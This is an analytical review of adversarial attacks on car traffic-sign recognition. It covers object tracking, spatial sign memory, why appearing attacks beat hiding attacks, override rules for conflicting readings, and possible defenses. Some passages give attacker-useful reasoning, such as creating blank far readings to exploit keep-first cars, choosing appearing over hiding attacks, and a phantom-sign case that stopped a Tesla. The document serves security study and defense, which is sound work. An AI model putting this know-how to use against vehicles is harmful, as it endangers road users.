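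Object tracking follows a detected object from frame to frame and predicts where it will be next. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019, a different team from the Jia and colleagues who altered the 40 km/h sign) describes the two thresholds that control tracking. The tracker starts a track when the detector has found the object in H consecutive frames, and deletes the track after R frames without a match. At 30 frames a second, the recommended settings are H = 6 and R = 60, so a false detection has to last a fifth of a second before it has any effect, and a real object has to disappear for two seconds before the tracker drops it.

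An attack needs 60 successful frames in a row to hide an object that already has a track. If the frames are independent, an attack that works in 98% of them has a 0.98^60 = 30% chance of doing this in any given two seconds. Other systems drop a track after fewer missed frames. Wang and colleagues also simulated the thresholds of two driving systems, Baidu's Apollo (H = 4, R = 6) and Autoware (H = 3, R = 5). At 20 frames a second, six missed frames last 0.3 seconds.

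An attacker can also exploit the tracker's predictions. The tracking study by Jia and colleagues describes an attack that erases the detector's box around an object and creates a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker treats the shifted box as the same object, calculates a false velocity and follows an empty patch of road. The real object stays untracked until the detector has found it in H more frames. On 20 clips of recorded driving, this attack worked nearly every time with three attacked frames, while only erasing the box worked in at most 25% of cases. The study's main examples are vehicles, such as a parked car that seems to pull out.

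Spatial memorization stores the class and position of a sign until the car has passed that position, however long it takes.

| Method | What the car keeps | For how long | What a hiding attack has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame voting | The latest readings | The length of the voting window | Win enough frames in every vote |
| Object tracking | The object's path and predicted position | Usually under 3 seconds after the last detection | Stop a track from starting, or outlast it |
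| Spatial memorization | The sign's class and position | Until the car passes the sign | Prevent every detection long enough to store |

A car can combine these methods, for example by voting on a sign before storing it.

### The memory experiment

To distinguish spatial memorization from tracking, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been. If the car remembered a speed limit, the limit would appear on the display as the car passed. If it remembered a stop sign, the stop icon would stay on until the car passed. The researchers ran each combination three times.

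Three of the cars remembered the sign every time, including the one that recognizes both stop signs and speed limits. The fourth, which recognizes only stop signs, never remembered it in 18 runs.

No ordinary tracker retains a sign for 60 seconds. The speed limits also appeared at the right place when no sign was visible, so the cars must have stored each sign's position as well as its class. The speed limits could not have come from a map, because the researchers had put up the signs temporarily on the roof of a parking structure.

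All three cars remembered a sign they had detected for one second, the shortest time tested, so a much shorter detection may be enough. The fourth car may still have a tracker, since the experiment could not detect memory lasting less than 20 seconds. The researchers call the design common, but they tested only four cars. Even if the sample were random, three out of four would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

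### From single frames to a whole approach

To model the effect of memory, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into memory segments, each just long enough for the car to detect a sign and memorize it. If this takes time t at speed v, each segment has length v × t. If the detector can detect an unaltered sign from distance d, the approach contains m = d/(vt) segments. At 30 mph, or 13.4 meters a second, a 30-meter approach contains 2.2 segments if t is one second.

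A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment, because a single failure puts the sign into memory. An appearing attack has to succeed in only one. If the attack's success rate in segment j is f_j and the segments are independent, the chances over the whole approach are:

- Hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m
- Appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_m)

In the researchers' example, an attack fails completely in one of two segments and works perfectly in the other, so its average success rate is 50%. It always works as an appearing attack but never as a hiding attack, because the car always memorizes the sign in the segment where the hiding attack fails.

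With five segments and the same success rate in each, the results are as follows.

| Success rate per segment | Hiding | Appearing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% | 93.8 points |
| 80% | 32.8% | 99.97% | 67.2 points |
| 90% | 59.0% | 99.999% | 41.0 points |
| 99% | 95.1% | almost 100% | 4.9 points |

With five segments, the difference is at most 93.8 points, although Wang and colleagues describe it as 93.8 points or more. It shrinks as the success rate moves away from 50% in either direction. With two segments, the maximum is 50 points. A hiding attack can still be reliable if it works almost everywhere. To hide a sign in 90% of approaches with five segments, it needs a success rate of about 98% in each segment.

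Experimenters usually measure success over fixed distance ranges, such as every five meters, which rarely match the memory segments. The researchers therefore raise each measured rate to the power m/n, where m is the number of memory segments and n is the number of measured ranges, before multiplying the results together. With 2.2 memory segments and six ranges, the power is 0.37.

### Is appearing ever harder than hiding?

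Wang and colleagues present a theorem that if a hiding attack and an appearing attack have the same success rate in every range, the appearing attack is at least as likely to succeed over the whole approach. The theorem holds under their formulas whenever the approach contains at least one memory segment, but the proof in the paper covers only a special case.

The proof expands the appearing formula into a sum over all combinations of successes and failures. Each term is a product of f^k for each success and (1 − f)^k for each failure, where k = m/n. The expansion is valid only if f^k + (1 − f)^k = 1. If the success rate f is strictly between 0 and 1, this requires k = 1, or exactly one memory segment per measured range. With f = 0.5 and k = 2, for example, f^k + (1 − f)^k is only 0.5.

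A different argument covers the general case. Let G be the geometric mean of the success rates f₁ to f_n, and Q the geometric mean of the failure rates 1 − f₁ to 1 − f_n. The chance of hiding is then G^m, and the chance of appearing is 1 − Q^m. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean of the same numbers, and the ordinary means of the success and failure rates add up to 1, so G + Q ≤ 1. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power of at least 1 cannot make it larger, so G^m + Q^m ≤ 1 too. Therefore G^m ≤ 1 − Q^m, which is the theorem.

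With less than one segment, the order can reverse, because the car passes the sign before it can memorize anything. If f = 0.5 and m = 0.5, the formulas give 71% for hiding and 29% for appearing.

The same asymmetry affects defenses. A defense against hiding attacks has to restore detection in only one memory segment, while a defense against appearing attacks has to block the false sign in every segment.

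### What the formulas do to published success rates

The theorem assumes equal success rates, but in practice hiding attacks often do better than appearing attacks in single frames. Wang and colleagues therefore applied their formulas to measured rates for printed stop signs. They used the three hiding attacks they had rebuilt for the production-car tests:

- RP2, the sticker attack in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*;
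- SIB, from *Seeing isn't Believing*, a 2019 paper by Zhao and colleagues;
- FTE, the hiding attack by the Jia and colleagues who altered the 40 km/h sign.

Under the original test conditions, the rebuilt versions of RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of their published success rates, and the rebuilt SIB succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with the published 60.5%.

The transfer figures in the table are averages over six detectors.

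| Hiding attack | White-box, single frames | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, single frames | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 meters but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 meters, and this weak range accounts for much of its low result. RP2 and FTE do better over the whole approach on unfamiliar detectors than on the ones used to compute their patterns, probably because the figures for unfamiliar detectors are averages. If a pattern hides the sign from one of six detectors at every distance, that detector alone adds about 17 percentage points to the average.

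Sign memory had the opposite effect on SIB's appearing version, raising its success. On the white-box detector, the attack worked in only 29.1% of frames, a third of the rate for hiding, but its calculated success over the whole approach was 87.6%, almost twice that for hiding. An attacker who compared only the single-frame rates would therefore choose the wrong attack for a car with memory. In the transfer test, appearing succeeded in 31.7% of frames and 64.2% of the time over the whole approach.

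Memory also makes some improvements to attacks less useful. Zhao and colleagues proposed a nested pattern for appearing attacks, with an inner part that works at close range and an outer part that works from farther away. When Wang and colleagues added it to RP2, the single-frame success rate rose from 67.6% to 82.8%. The success rate over the whole approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler pattern already worked well enough at some point along the way.

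These results do not exactly match the printed formulas. The simpler pattern worked in 100% of frames between 5 and 10 meters, so the appearing formula should give 100% rather than 98.2%. For FTE, the hiding formula gives about 2% rather than 5.2%. The probable cause is the paper's rule of using the ordinary average of the rates when a memory segment covers several measured ranges, which reduces the effect of one very good or very bad range.

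The measured rates are also uncertain. In the 2024 tests, SIB hid the sign from YOLO v3 in 99.2% of frames between 15 and 20 meters. In the earlier study by Wang and colleagues, which used images supplied by SIB's creators, it hid the sign in about 10% of frames at that distance. Between 5 and 10 meters, that version hid the sign in no frames, which would make the whole product zero.

### The unknown memorization time

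The whole-approach figures are averages over three speeds (25, 30 and 35 mph) and 20 possible memorization times, from 0.05 seconds to one second. The lower end is a single frame at 20 frames a second, and the upper end is the shortest display in the memory experiment. SIB's 45.1% therefore combines very different results. At 30 mph over 30 meters, the printed formula gives these figures for its white-box rates:

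| Assumed memorization time | Memory segments | Chance of hiding the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.2 | 70% |
| 0.5 seconds | 4.5 | 50% |
| 0.25 seconds | 8.9 | 25% |
| 0.1 seconds | 22 | 3% |
| 0.05 seconds | 45 | 0.1% |

The same pattern would usually defeat a car that needs a full second, but almost never one that needs a single frame. Averaging over all 20 times assumes, without evidence, that they are equally likely.

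Experiments on older systems suggest that a car can memorize a sign quickly. The Mobileye camera recognized a sign projected for a tenth of a second but missed signs projected more briefly, which Nassi and colleagues attribute to its frame rate. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues added a stop sign to a digital billboard advertisement for 125 milliseconds, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. If a car could memorize a sign this quickly, the SIB pattern would hide it only about 3% to 6% of the time.

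These experiments measured how long a system needs to recognize a sign and react, which may differ from the time it needs to store the sign. The signs were clear pictures, whereas a sign that briefly escapes a hiding attack may still be hard to read. Still, some production systems have acted on a sign seen for much less than a second.

Speed has a similar effect, because a slower car has more time to detect the sign. With a memorization time of one second, SIB's chance of hiding the sign over 30 meters falls from 70% at 30 mph to 12% at 5 mph, the speed used in the production-car tests.

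### Where the formulas may mislead

The formulas assume that success in one segment is independent of success in the next, but the pattern, the weather and the car's detector stay the same throughout an approach. For example, a pattern might hide the sign for the whole approach on half of all days, when the light is right, and never on the others. Its success rate in each of five segments would be 50%, but it would hide the sign on 50% of approaches, instead of the 3.1% given by the formula. An appearing attack that depended on the light in the same way would also succeed 50% of the time, instead of 96.9%. This correlation makes hiding attacks more likely to succeed and appearing attacks less likely to, which narrows the difference between them.

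The formulas also treat the share of frames in which an attack works as its chance of success in a whole segment. This is reasonable if a car memorizes a sign from a single frame, but some cars may need a full second of unbroken detections (20 frames in a row). An attack that hides the sign in a random half of the frames would almost always succeed against such a car, because the chance of 20 consecutive detections in a three-second approach is about 1 in 50,000. An appearing attack that worked in a random half of the frames would almost always fail for the same reason. Hiding would then be easier at equal single-frame rates, contrary to the theorem. This is an extreme case, since real errors tend to cluster at certain distances, but it shows that which attack is easier depends on how a car confirms a sign as well as on whether it remembers one.

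Detecting a stop sign late may be useless. At 30 mph, an icon that appears 8 meters before the sign comes too late for the car to stop, yet the formula counts it as a failure of the attack. If only distances from 15 to 30 meters count, where the car can still stop in time, SIB's chance of success at a memorization time of 0.05 seconds rises from 0.1% to 94%. The attack does not account for all of this success, since YOLO v3 detected even an unaltered sign in only 80% of frames between 20 and 25 meters in the earlier study by Wang and colleagues. The researchers applied the hiding formula to stop signs, but it is better suited to speed limit signs, which a car can read at the last moment.

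### Does memory explain why hiding failed on real cars?

Wang and colleagues tested six patterns on each of five sign functions in production cars, and 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect. They suggest that sign memory may be a major reason.

| Function tested | Does the car remember signs? | Patterns that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop signs | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop signs | Yes | 2 of 6 |
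| Car 2, speed limits | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limits | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limits | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Memory does not appear to be the main obstacle to hiding a sign. All six patterns failed on Car 1, which has no sign memory, and the only two successes were on Car 2, which has it. Memory also cannot explain why those two patterns hid stop signs from Car 2 while none of the six hid speed limit signs, since Car 2 remembers both kinds.

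The failures on Car 1 are not decisive. Even a car without sign memory would have had many chances to detect the sign, because the last 30 meters take about 13 seconds at 5 mph. A fairly brief detection in that time may have been enough to display the stop icon and defeat the attack. Each pattern also had only three runs per function, and three failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 63%.

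The researchers see support for their explanation in the recalculated transfer rates, which average 12.6%. This is much closer to the 6.7% they observed on the cars than the single-frame average of 39.1%. However, the calculation assumes speeds of 25 to 35 mph, and the same formula would give much lower rates at 5 mph. At that speed, a pattern would need to succeed in about 98% of one-second segments over 30 meters to have a 50% chance of working in all three runs. If the model is right, the two successful patterns must have hidden the stop sign from Car 2 almost continuously.

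The consistency of the results is also evidence against each run having an independent chance of success. Every combination either worked in all three runs or failed in all three. If each run had a separate 12.6% chance of success, the probability of all 30 combinations being this consistent would be less than 1 in 100,000. Whether a pattern works seems to depend mostly on how well it matches the car's detector, and much less on luck during a particular approach.

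This suggests that many of the attacks may have failed simply because the patterns had little effect on the cars' detectors. Memory would then have mattered only where a pattern worked for part of the car's approach to the sign. The researchers list several possible reasons for the differences between functions. A manufacturer might tune a detector to avoid false alarms, which would make signs easier to hide, or put more effort into one type of sign than another. The icon on the display is not enough to distinguish between these causes.

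### An appearing attack on two production cars

If memory helps appearing attacks, they should work better than hiding attacks on production cars. The 2025 test by Ma and colleagues fits this prediction. Their method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image generator to make a picture that a detector detects as a sign. The attacker describes the sign but replaces its most recognizable feature, for example with a painted ghost instead of the word "STOP". The software then adjusts the generator's inputs to raise the detector's score for the sign, while a second term in the loss keeps the picture close to the description.

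On the two cars, DiffSign succeeded in 97% of passes, compared with 7% of combinations in the hiding test. The two studies used different patterns and did not test both attacks on the same cars, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory. Ma and colleagues also did not report whether each car had spatial memorization.

The pattern for the 5 km/h limit also worked in so many single frames that its success hardly depended on sign memory. On a sunny day, it fooled YOLO v5 in 97.7% of frames. A second detector, Faster R-CNN, reported the false limit in 84% of frames, even though the researchers had not used it to compute the pattern. A car with a similar detector would probably have displayed the false limit with any method of combining frames that kept the reading until the car had passed.

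Their stop sign pattern would be a better test, because its success varied more with distance. On YOLO v4, it worked in every frame closer than 10 meters but in only 17% of frames between 25 and 30 meters. The formula for a car with memory gives a 100% chance that this false sign appears. A hiding attack with the same rates would have a 24% chance of success at 30 mph, even with a memorization time of one second. At night, the pattern's overall single-frame rate was only 47.8%, yet Ma and colleagues expect memory to raise its success on production systems to 100%. They drove the production cars only on a sunny afternoon, so they have not tested this prediction.

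## What sign memory does with a sign that changes class

A detector can assign an altered sign different classes at different distances. It may read a 40 sign correctly at 30 meters, miss it for a few frames, and then read it as 60 at 20 meters. A car with sign memory then has two readings for one position, and its override rule determines which one the driver sees.

Wang and colleagues discuss this problem briefly at the end of their paper and leave testing to later work. If a later reading does not override an earlier one, they expect the segment farthest from the sign to determine the result. If it does, the nearest segment determines the result for speed limits, because the car displays a limit only as it passes the sign. Stop signs are harder to judge because their icon comes on during the approach. The driver might see the correct and incorrect icons alternately or together, and the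 researchers think "success" may then need a new definition.

### Formulas for three override rules

Wang and colleagues do not express this analysis in formulas. The formulas below extend their model, but they do not come from any published source and have not been tested on cars.

The memory segments are numbered from 1, the farthest, to m, the nearest. In segment j, the car stores the wrong class with probability w_j, the right class with probability c_j, and nothing with probability h_j. These three probabilities add up to 1. We assume that the wrong class is always the same one and that the segments are independent.

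A keep-first car stores the first reading it gets and ignores the rest. It shows the wrong sign if it reads nothing for some number of segments and then reads the wrong class:

w₁ + h₁ × w₂ + h₁ × h₂ × w₃ + …

A keep-last car replaces the stored reading whenever it gets a new one. The formula is the same, but it starts from the sign and works outward:

w_m + h_m × w_(m−1) + h_m × h_(m−1) × w_(m−2) + …

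A keep-both car stores every class it reads, so there are two results to calculate:

- The right sign is missing: (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × … × (1 − c_m)
- The wrong sign appears at least once: 1 − (1 − w₁) × (1 − w₂) × … × (1 − w_m)

These are the formulas for hiding and appearing attacks again.

Suppose someone alters a 40 sign to read 60, and the car stores 60 with probabilities of 5%, 50%, 90%, 95% and 95% in five segments, from far to near. Otherwise it stores 40, so no segment is blank. The average success rate across the segments is 67%, but no memory rule produces that figure.

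| How the car combines its readings | Chance that it shows 60 | Chance that it does not show 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-first | 5% | 5% |
| Keep-last | 95% | 95% |
| Majority of the five segments | 90% | 90% |
| Keep-both | 99.99% | 2.0% |

The last row also gives the limits for every other rule that shows one of the stored readings. A car using such a rule must show 60 if 60 is the only reading it has stored, which happens in 2.0% of approaches, and cannot show 60 if it has never stored it. Depending on the override rule, a misclassification attack can therefore be almost as hard as hiding a sign or almost as easy as inventing one.

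Unlike the hiding formula, the keep-first and keep-last results each depend on a single segment when there are no blanks, so they are unaffected by how many segments there are or whether they are independent. The unknown memorization time also matters much less. Varying it moved one pattern's chance of hiding a sign from 70% to 0.1%, but here it only changes how far from the sign the deciding segment begins and ends.

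### Blank segments at long range

In the example, the attack fails on a keep-first car because the car nearly always reads the sign correctly from far away. But a car stores nothing until it can read the sign. If rain, darkness or a poor camera makes the far segments blank, the first reading comes from closer up, where the attack works better and can succeed.

| Segments in which the car reads nothing | Keep-first | Keep-last |
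|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 95% |
| The farthest | 50% | 95% |
| The two farthest | 90% | 95% |
| The three farthest | 95% | 95% |

Blanks can have this effect even if they don't occur in every approach. For example, the car might read nothing in the farthest segment in 80% of approaches, 60 in 1% and 40 in 19%. If the first reading after a blank is 60 half the time, the keep-first rule stores 60 in 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 41% of approaches.

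An attacker could create the blanks on purpose, with a pattern that hides the sign at long range and changes its class closer up. Hiding patterns transfer to unfamiliar detectors better than targeted ones, so this might be easier than making a distant camera read 60. The pattern would still have to hide the sign in every far segment, because one correct reading would fix the limit at 40.

For a car that keeps its last reading, only missed readings near the sign matter. If glare hides the sign for the last 10 meters, the car keeps whatever it read before that.

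### A targeted attack at different distances

Jia and colleagues provide the best available figures for a targeted attack at different distances. They filmed their altered 40 sign with phone cameras and calculated the share of frames that YOLO v5 classified as 60, using more than 200 frames for each rate. They first mounted the sign about 1.5 meters high, then about 5.5 meters high, which is closer to the height of a sign over a motorway.

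| Distance | Sign at 1.5 m | Sign at 5.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 3% | 57% |
| 20–25 m | 54% | 96% |

A car that keeps the first reading it stores, and can read the sign from 30 meters, would therefore show 60 in about 3% of approaches to the low sign and 57% of approaches to the high one. These estimates assume that the chance of storing 60 in a five-meter segment equals the share of frames read as 60 there. At 50 km/h, a car covers each segment in about a third of a second.

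These rates count only the frames in which the detector read the clean sign correctly, and beyond 25 meters it often didn't. To allow for this, we can assume that the car gets no reading of the altered sign when it could not have read the clean one, and that it always gets some reading between 20 and 25 meters.

| Approaches with no reading beyond 25 m | Keep-first, low sign | Keep-first, high sign |
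|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 57% |
| Half | 29% | 77% |
| All | 54% | 96% |

A worse camera makes this attack more likely to succeed, as in the invented example. For the low sign, the attack is 18 times as likely to succeed against a camera that reads signs at 25 meters as against one that reads them at 30.

For a car that keeps the last reading, the order of the two signs may reverse. Jia and colleagues report that raising the sign lowered the success rate by 45% within 10 meters. The rate for the high sign is therefore at most 55%, whether they mean percentage points or a relative change. But a car might never use frames taken that close to the sign. If a windshield camera is 1.3 meters above the road and its view extends 20 degrees upward, a sign mounted 5.5 meters high leaves the view when it is still about 12 meters away. The last reading would then come from farther out, where the attack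 may work better.

At night, the targeted attack on the low sign almost failed within 10 meters. A car that keeps its last reading would recover the right limit if the detector read 40 in those frames. If the detector read nothing, the car would keep its reading from between 10 and 20 meters, where the attack generally worked best. Jia and colleagues report only how often the detector read 60, so their figures fit both possibilities. To predict what a car with memory would show, experimenters have to report the separate rates of wrong, right and missing readings at each distance.

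The 93% success rate in their road test is weak evidence about the far segments. At a steady speed, each five-meter stretch of a 30-meter approach supplies a sixth of the frames. Success rates of 3% and 54% in the two farthest stretches would hold the average to 76%, even if the attack succeeded in every frame of the other four. The calculation probably left out most of the distant frames because the detector could not read the clean sign in them. The 93% rate is therefore a fair guide to the attack's effect on a keep-last car, but not on a keep-first car.

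### Combining classes over several frames

The pure rules are useful for calculation, but published recognition systems use something in between. Some add up the evidence for each class before choosing one. Bahlmann, Zhu and colleagues (2005), in *A System for Traffic Sign Detection, Tracking, and Recognition*, describe a system from Siemens for German speed limits and no-passing signs. In each frame t, the software calculates how poorly the image fits each class l, as d_t(l) = −ln p(x_t | l), where p is the probability density of such an image for that class. It then adds these values over the T frames in which it has tracked the sign:

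D(l) = the sum over t of a^(T−t) × d_t(l), with a below 1

The system assigns the sign the class with the smallest total. Because a is below 1, older frames count for less. The researchers chose this weighting because a sign is larger and easier to classify in later frames.

A single high-confidence frame can outweigh several low-confidence ones in such a sum. Suppose four frames each favor "limit 40" over "limit 60" by 2 to 1, while one frame favors 60 by 100 to 1. With equal weights, 60 wins regardless of that frame's position, because the other four together favor 40 by only 16 to 1. With a = 0.8, 60 still wins if that frame is last but narrowly loses if it is first. The weighting moves the system toward keep-last without ignoring the early frames.

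This kind of fusion is suited to correcting random errors. *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures* reports that networks were significantly more robust to 13 kinds of simulated camera failure when they classified a sliding window of frames instead of a single frame. If a camera fault spoils only a few frames, the network can still use the others. Because an altered sign stays altered in every frame, the window helps against it only if the pattern fails to fool the network at some distances.

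A system can also use fusion to detect a sign but not to classify it. The method in the patent *Method for traffic sign detection* combines detection scores over several frames, then classifies the area if the combined score suggests a sign. This makes the sign harder to hide but does not by itself make the classification more reliable.

### A rule for replacing a stored class

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) gives the most explicit override rule, in a research system called Edge-TSR that runs on a small computer that fits on a dashboard. The system tracks each sign and stores its last five readings, with the classifier's confidence in each. It locks a class once at least three of the five readings agree and their average confidence is high enough. After that, another class can replace it only if that class also has at least three readings and its average confidence is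 higher by a set margin. Readings of "unknown" cannot displace a locked sign.

The outcome depends on confidence as well as order, so the rule is neither keep-first nor keep-last. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the system has locked "limit 40" from far away with an average confidence of 0.75. Three later readings of 60 will replace it if their average confidence is above 0.85. If the system had instead locked 60 with a confidence of 0.95, no number of correct readings could replace it, since their average would have to be above 1.05. This assumes that the system compares new readings with the confidence from the time of locking. An attacker who causes a very confident early misreading can therefore make the system keep it, but later readings can still replace a less confident one.

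Mishra and colleagues also tested what happens without parts of the rule, on ordinary signs in video from Indian roads at night.

| Version | Share of signs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Each frame separately | 64.8% |
| Lock on the first confident reading | 62.6% |
| Majority vote without locking | 65.2% |
| Full rule | 75.3% |

The version that locks on the first confident reading is close to keep-first, and it did slightly worse than having no memory because it kept early mistakes and blocked later corrections. This gives carmakers a reason to avoid a strict keep-first rule even if they ignore attacks. The result does not show which rule they chose, and the researchers did not test the system on altered signs.

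Edge-TSR also suggests how long a car might need to store a sign. In a road trial, it made about five detections a second, so at the top speed of 71 km/h the car moved about 4 meters between detections. At that speed, three matching readings would take at least 0.4 seconds and 8 meters. However, the lock applies to the tracked object, not to a place on the road, so this is not spatial memorization.

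A stricter rule can make a system miss a sign whose class keeps changing. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that reads temporary speed limits at roadworks. The system accepts a limit only after tracking the sign continuously for at least 15 frames and reading the same limit in at least 80% of them. If it were equally likely to read a sign as 40 or 60 in each frame, either limit would reach 12 out of 15 frames only about 3.5% of the time. Otherwise, the system would accept neither limit, so an attacker who wanted a false 60 would fail, but the effect would be the same as hiding the sign.

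### What manuals and patents describe

Carmakers' manuals describe what a car does when it passes one sign after another, but they are a weaker guide to how it handles two different readings of the same sign.

*Traffic Sign Display Indication*, from Mazda's manual for the CX-30, says that the car displays a speed limit after passing the sign and replaces it when the camera recognizes a new sign with a different limit. The 2023 CX-30 is one of five models from which Wang and colleagues drew their four test cars, though they do not say which four. If Mazda's software treated a second reading of the same sign like a new sign, the car would be keep-last. But the manual describes the display, and the software may settle on one reading before the car reaches the sign.

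Another Mazda rule removes false low limits more readily than false high ones. If the car exceeds the displayed limit by 30 km/h or more, the limit disappears after a certain time, unless the navigation system also has a limit for the road. If the car misreads a 100 sign as 60 and the driver continues at 100, the false limit will eventually disappear. If the car misreads a 60 sign as 100, the rule applies only if the driver goes at least 130.

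Toyota's cars can show more than one sign at once. Toyota's *Road Sign Assist (RSA)* lists stop signs, speed limits, yield signs and warnings among the supported types, and says that some versions show signs overlapping. A Toyota manual says that the Prius screen shows at most two signs, and that other types of sign can appear stacked under the current speed limit. A car that read the same stop sign as both a stop sign and a 45 limit might therefore show both. Two different speed limits are less likely to appear together, because the display has one place for the current limit. Toyota also warns that the system may miss or misread a sign that the camera detects only briefly.

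Honda's *About Traffic Sign Recognition System* says that the car shows a recognized sign for a programmed time and distance. This restricts how long any false speed limit stays on the display, so a wrong reading may disappear before the next sign.

The patent *Traffic sign determination device* describes a system that uses both a camera and a map. It keeps reporting the sign recognized by the camera to the driver until the car reaches the end of the current road link, a stretch of road in the map data. If the camera misread the sign, a correct map would not fix the error until then. The patent is evidence that engineers considered this rule, but it doesn't show that any car uses it.

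Some designs display the more cautious sign instead of the newer one. According to Mazda's *Traffic Sign Display Indication* for the Mazda2, the car displays a speed limit for bad weather only if the wipers are running and the limit is lower than the one already displayed. The Japanese patent *SIGN RECOGNITION DISPLAY DEVICE* describes a device intended to show information "on a safe side" even when the camera has read a sign for a neighboring road.

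The same caution, applied to two readings of one sign, would give a keep-lowest rule. This rule protects against false high limits but makes false low ones easier to cause. With the success rates from the worked example and no blanks, an attacker trying to make a 40 sign read as 60 would succeed in only 2.0% of approaches, because a single reading of 40 would keep the limit at 40, while an attacker trying to make it read as 20 would succeed in 99.99%. Which error is preferable depends on the road, since a false low limit can cause sudden braking.

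### Stop signs and the timing of the icon

A driver who sees a stop icon for one second and then a 45 limit has received the warning, at least briefly. Whether the attack has succeeded depends on what the driver needed and when. We can apply the five success rates from the worked example to a stop sign that the car may misread as a speed limit, assuming the driver has to start braking at the end of the second segment.

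| Definition of success | Keep-first | Keep-last | Keep-both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stop icon never appears | 5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| The stop icon is absent when braking must start | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| A wrong reading takes the icon's place or joins it at some point | 5% | 99.99% | 99.99% |

On the keep-last car, the same pattern succeeds in 2%, 50% or nearly 100% of approaches, depending on the definition of success. The car has a 95% chance of storing the wrong class at the end of the approach. An error at that point would decide the result for a speed limit, but it comes too late to affect braking.

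The middle definition seems the most useful, because it measures whether the driver has the warning in time to act. It doesn't account for drivers who noticed the icon before it disappeared, or for drivers confused by a changing display. If the car brakes by itself, its software might keep braking for a stop sign that it has since reclassified, or it might release the brakes.

A car's display rules can remove the far segments. The CX-30 shows a stop sign icon only at about 40 km/h or slower, and removes the icon after a certain time. A driver approaching at 50 km/h would see no icon until the car slowed to about 40 km/h, even if the sign were unaltered.

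These figures use the speed-limit example for convenience. Real rates for stop signs may be lower, because turning a stop sign into a speed-limit sign was the hardest of the three targeted changes that Zimmer and colleagues simulated.

### What a defense has to protect

A defense for a keep-first car has to ensure that the first stored reading is correct. This is difficult because the sign appears smallest then, and the software has only a few pixels to check. Waiting for a larger image would help against a pattern that works from far away and fails close up, but it can also help the attacker. In the worked example, ignoring the farthest segment raises the attacker's chance from 5% to 50%.

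A car that keeps the last reading needs that reading to be correct close to the sign, where the image is usually best. At 50 km/h, the car covers the last 10 meters in 0.7 seconds. It could use that time to run a slower, more robust classifier once, on the clearest image, instead of on every frame. The result would come early enough for a speed limit but too late for a stop sign.

In those last meters, the wider viewing angle makes even a clean sign harder for the camera to read, and it also hinders the attack. A car whose path runs 3 meters to the side of a sign sees it at about 31 degrees from 5 meters away. Jia and colleagues found that large angles weakened their targeted attack at very short and very long distances.

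When sign memory keeps both classes, restoring the right sign is easier than keeping out the wrong one, just as restoring a hidden sign is easier than keeping out an invented one. A majority rule requires protection in most segments.

A car could also require its first and last readings to agree. In the worked example, both would be wrong in only 4.75% of approaches (0.05 × 0.95), so this rule would stop nearly all false readings of 60. But both would also be right in only 4.75%. In the remaining 90.5%, the car would accept neither reading and would have to rely on a map or the old limit.

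### A change of class as an alarm

A metal sign does not change its message while a car approaches it, so the software could treat a change in the sign's class as a warning. In the worked example, the car reads both 40 and 60 at least once in 98% of approaches, so an alarm triggered by any change would catch nearly all of them.

Ordinary signs also change class. Mishra and colleagues found that the label of the same sign changed from one observation to the next 2.23% of the time with majority voting alone and 0.69% of the time with the full locking rule. If a sign gives 30 readings and the changes are independent, 48% of ordinary signs would change class at least once with voting and 18% with locking. Real changes probably cluster on a few difficult signs, which would lower both figures, and the test was a hard one, with night driving in dense traffic. Even so, a single change is much too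 common to serve as an alarm.

The pair of classes is not a reliable clue to an attack either. Most of the classification errors Bahlmann and colleagues saw came from blurry images and from similar signs, such as 60 and 80 or 100 and 120. An attacker would probably also choose a similar pair, since it requires the smallest alteration. In the footage from Jia and colleagues, confidence in the right class also fell sharply and confidence in wrong ones rose in some distant frames of the clean sign.

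A better alarm would require two stable results, such as three confident readings of 40 followed by three of 60. A blurred sign should rarely produce both. None of the studies discussed here measured how often ordinary signs produce both, and the rate would have to be very low for the alarm to be useful. If one sign in 100,000 were altered and the alarm went off at 1% of ordinary signs, there would be about 1,000 false alarms for every altered sign.

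Electronic signs would need an exception because their message can change as a vehicle approaches. The roadworks system described earlier has to read message boards that rotate between several messages.

An alarm based on changes would also miss the strongest attacks. If the car stores the wrong class with 99% probability in each of five segments, it reads both classes in only about 5% of approaches. Such an attack succeeds under every override rule, usually without any change in the readings that could trigger the alarm.

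### The missing experiment

Researchers could find out which rule a car uses without an adversarial pattern. They could adapt the memory experiment by Wang and colleagues to show the car two ordinary signs, such as 25 and 45 mph, one after the other in the same position.

An experimenter would park the car, show the 25 sign for three seconds, replace it with the 45 sign for three seconds, remove it, and drive past the empty position. The experimenter would then repeat the test in the opposite order. The two results together identify the rule:

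| Display after 25, then 45 | Display after 45, then 25 | Likely rule |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 45 | Keep-first |
| 45 | 25 | Keep-last |
| 25 | 25 | Keep-lowest |
| 45 | 45 | Keep-highest |
| Both | Both | Keep-both |
| No new limit | No new limit | The car rejects contradictory readings |

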